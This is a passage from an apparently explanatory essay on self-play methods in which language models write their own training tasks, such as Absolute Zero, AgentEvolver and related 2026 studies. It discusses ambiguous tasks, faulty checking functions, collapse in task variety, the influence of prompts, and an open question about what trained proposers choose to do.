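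| Average success before and after | 12.0% to 23.5% | 15.8% to 36.1% (7B), 29.8% to 52.3% (14B) |

The two sets of gains come from different benchmarks and can't be compared directly. AgentEvolver's are larger, but bigger models wrote the tasks and judged the attempts, so the trained models may have benefited from the bigger models' abilities. (The table leaves out two further training techniques, which raised the averages to 45.2% and 57.6%.) In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, the 8B model wrote the tasks and judged the attempts itself. Over 60% of its average gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. In the airline environment, success rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%.

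Exploring first seems to matter. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, in which the same model writes tasks from the tools' documentation and judges success itself. The earlier method raised average success only from 12.0% to 12.9%. But it also lacked the checking functions, so the difference can't be attributed to exploration alone.

Training on AgentEvolver's tasks worked nearly as well as training on tasks written by people. The 7B model averaged 36.1% after training on AgentEvolver's tasks and 37.5% after training on the benchmarks' own tasks. For the 14B model, the averages were 52.3% and 57.4%. Training on a mixture of both worked best, with averages of 43.6% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 14B model. But the skills didn't always transfer between benchmarks. After the 7B model trained on tasks for BFCL, the other benchmark, which tests tool use, its success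 rate on AppWorld was 1.2%, no better than the 1.8% it started with.

Neither system trained the model that wrote the tasks, so both are evidence that model-written tasks are useful for training, but not that a model can learn to write better ones. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains the task-writing model, or proposer, in an environment. The proposer acts first, marking subtasks as it goes, and then states a task. The system saves the state of the environment at each mark and at the end, which gives it a real outcome to compare the solver's work with. It estimates difficulty from eight attempts, as Absolute Zero does, and the proposer gets no reward for a task whose completion can't be verified.

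### When a task is hard for the wrong reason

A low solve rate can mean that a task is hard or that it is unclear. One task in Zhou and colleagues' study was "Help me return one of my latest orders", with no indication of which order. Suppose a customer has four recent orders and the checking function accepts only one of them. An agent that guesses will succeed 25% of the time. Under Absolute Zero's rule, the proposer would receive a reward of 0.75, although the solver could learn nothing from the task except to guess.

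Zhou and colleagues checked how often such problems occurred, though they didn't use that reward. One of them read 50 attempts at tasks from the shop environment for each of four versions of the method. Even in the full version, a large share of the failures were not the agent's fault, mainly because the instructions left out information it needed. An example solution can't reveal such an omission, because the proposer can use details missing from the instructions, such as which order the task refers to. Saving the environment's state, as in *Explorer-Zero*, proves that an outcome is possible but can't reveal the omission either.

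Absolute Zero mostly avoids ambiguity, since a program and an input fully determine the output. The exception is induction, where many programs can fit the same examples and the proposer's message is supposed to narrow them down. The system doesn't constrain this message, so a vague or misleading one could raise the proposer's reward by making the task harder.

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a possible fix, which is to reward the proposer for a task's training value instead of its difficulty. The method calculates how training on the task would change the solver's weights and compares this with the change that would improve the solver on a set of reference problems. The reward is higher when the two changes point in more similar directions. Guessing games should score poorly because they don't push the weights in any consistent direction. But for coding, the method needs an outside set of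 problems with known solutions, so someone still has to decide what the solver should get better at.

### When the checker is wrong

Filtering proposed tasks can make bad checking functions more common. When Zhou and colleagues required only that a task's example solution pass its checking function, fewer tasks were impossible, but more of the checking functions accepted work that didn't follow the instruction, and some accepted an agent that had done nothing.

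Here is how that can happen, with invented numbers. Say 5% of draft tasks have a checking function that accepts anything, and the other 95% have a strict one that the example solution passes only 10% of the time. All of the lenient tasks survive the filter, but only 9.5% of the original drafts survive with a strict function. Lenient functions then make up

5 / (5 + 9.5) ≈ 34%

of the surviving tasks. Requiring the three failure examples to fail removed every such error from the 50 attempts that Zhou and colleagues read. That is a good result, although zero in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of several percent.

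A language model acting as judge can cause the same trouble. In AgentEvolver, training with a simple judge hardly improved the agent. When Zhai, Tao and colleagues kept the same tasks but gave the judge the reference solution and explicit scoring rules, such as a score of zero for irrelevant or repeated steps, the results came close to those from human-written tasks.

### Collapse onto a few kinds of task

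A proposer can also keep earning rewards with small variations on one idea. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes this as a particular risk in fields with no automatic checker, such as interpreting metaphors. Nothing there corrects the proposer's tendency to sample high-probability outputs, so it tends to produce tidy, familiar tasks. Difficulty is also poorly defined in these fields, so tasks may alternate between trivial and impossibly hard.

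Simple measures of variety can miss repetition. Many systems penalise a proposer for writing similar questions in the same batch, but it can still repeat questions from earlier batches. It can also change the story and the numbers while testing the same skill each time. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls these the local and surface "diversity illusions". Its method compares questions across rounds of training and measures variety by the reasoning skills the solver uses rather than by the questions' wording.

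This makes one of Absolute Zero's more encouraging results harder to interpret. As training went on, the proposer's programs became more complex and differed more from the examples in its prompt, although neither was part of the reward. But Zhao and colleagues measured differences in the structure of the code and in the answers, so the programs could still have exercised a narrow range of skills. The prompt also included an instruction to make the programs differ from the examples, so the variety wasn't spontaneous.

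The solver's answers can lose variety too. Reinforcement learning can narrow them until the solver always gives the same answer to a given problem, which makes its solve rate either 0 or 1. The proposer earns no reward at either rate, so it has no signal to learn from. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that this happened with one reinforcement learning method but not with another that kept the solver's answers varied.

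Filtering also reduced variety in Zhou and colleagues' study when Llama 3.1 8B proposed the tasks. Its tasks had example solutions of many lengths, but the lengths varied much less among the tasks that passed the filter. When the 70B version proposed the tasks, filtering hardly changed the range of lengths. Low variety can also hurt training. When the researchers trained on 200 calculation tasks, generating more attempts per task improved success on those tasks but slightly reduced it on the test. With 800 tasks, more attempts improved both.

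### How much the prompt still decides

These systems need no human-written training tasks, but their designers largely determine what kind of task the model writes. Absolute Zero's prompt requires "deep algorithmic reasoning" and suggests techniques such as dynamic programming and recursion. AgentEvolver receives a description of the objects in its environment and the available actions. In the main experiments, its designers also specified that each task should be hard and involve two objects, three of their attributes and three operations.

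As with Voyager's curriculum, it is unclear whether the ability to propose good tasks comes from the prompt or the weights. Training makes this easier to investigate, because one could train a proposer with one prompt and then test it with another. If it still wrote varied tasks of the right difficulty, the ability would be in the weights. Zhao and colleagues' test with a fixed prompt doesn't answer the question, because they used that prompt throughout training.

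### Would a trained proposer choose better when left free?

None of the three main studies tests whether training a model to write useful training tasks also improves the tasks it chooses when nobody asks it for a task, so the question appears to be open.

Training a model to propose tasks may help, because it gives the model practice at judging whether a task is new and how hard it will be, a skill that Nachkov and colleagues' small agent seemed to lack. Absolute Zero's proposer also wrote much more ambitious programs than prime checkers, such as one that searches a list for consecutive numbers that add up to a target.

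A task can be good for training without being a good use of an agent's time. The learnability reward is zero for a task the model always completes correctly, but someone who leaves an agent alone with a city's budget would probably want that kind of work, and would have little use for a task the agent fails three times out of four. The reward doesn't measure whether anyone needs the result, so a model trained this way might write a clever puzzle about the budget. Self-Challenging Agents and AgentEvolver give even less reason to expect training to change which tasks a model chooses, because their trained models only practised solving tasks.

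The experiment would take fairly little work, because Zhao and colleagues have released their models and code, and Kozachek and Srivastava have already run a version of Qwen2.5-7B in their folders of records. Researchers could give the prompt "Do what you want." to three versions of the model in the same folders: one before training, one trained only to solve tasks, and one trained to both propose and solve them. The second version matters because getting better at solving problems may by itself change the work a model chooses. People would then have to judge whether the chosen tasks were worth doing, since neither a solve rate nor a count of distinct tasks measures that.
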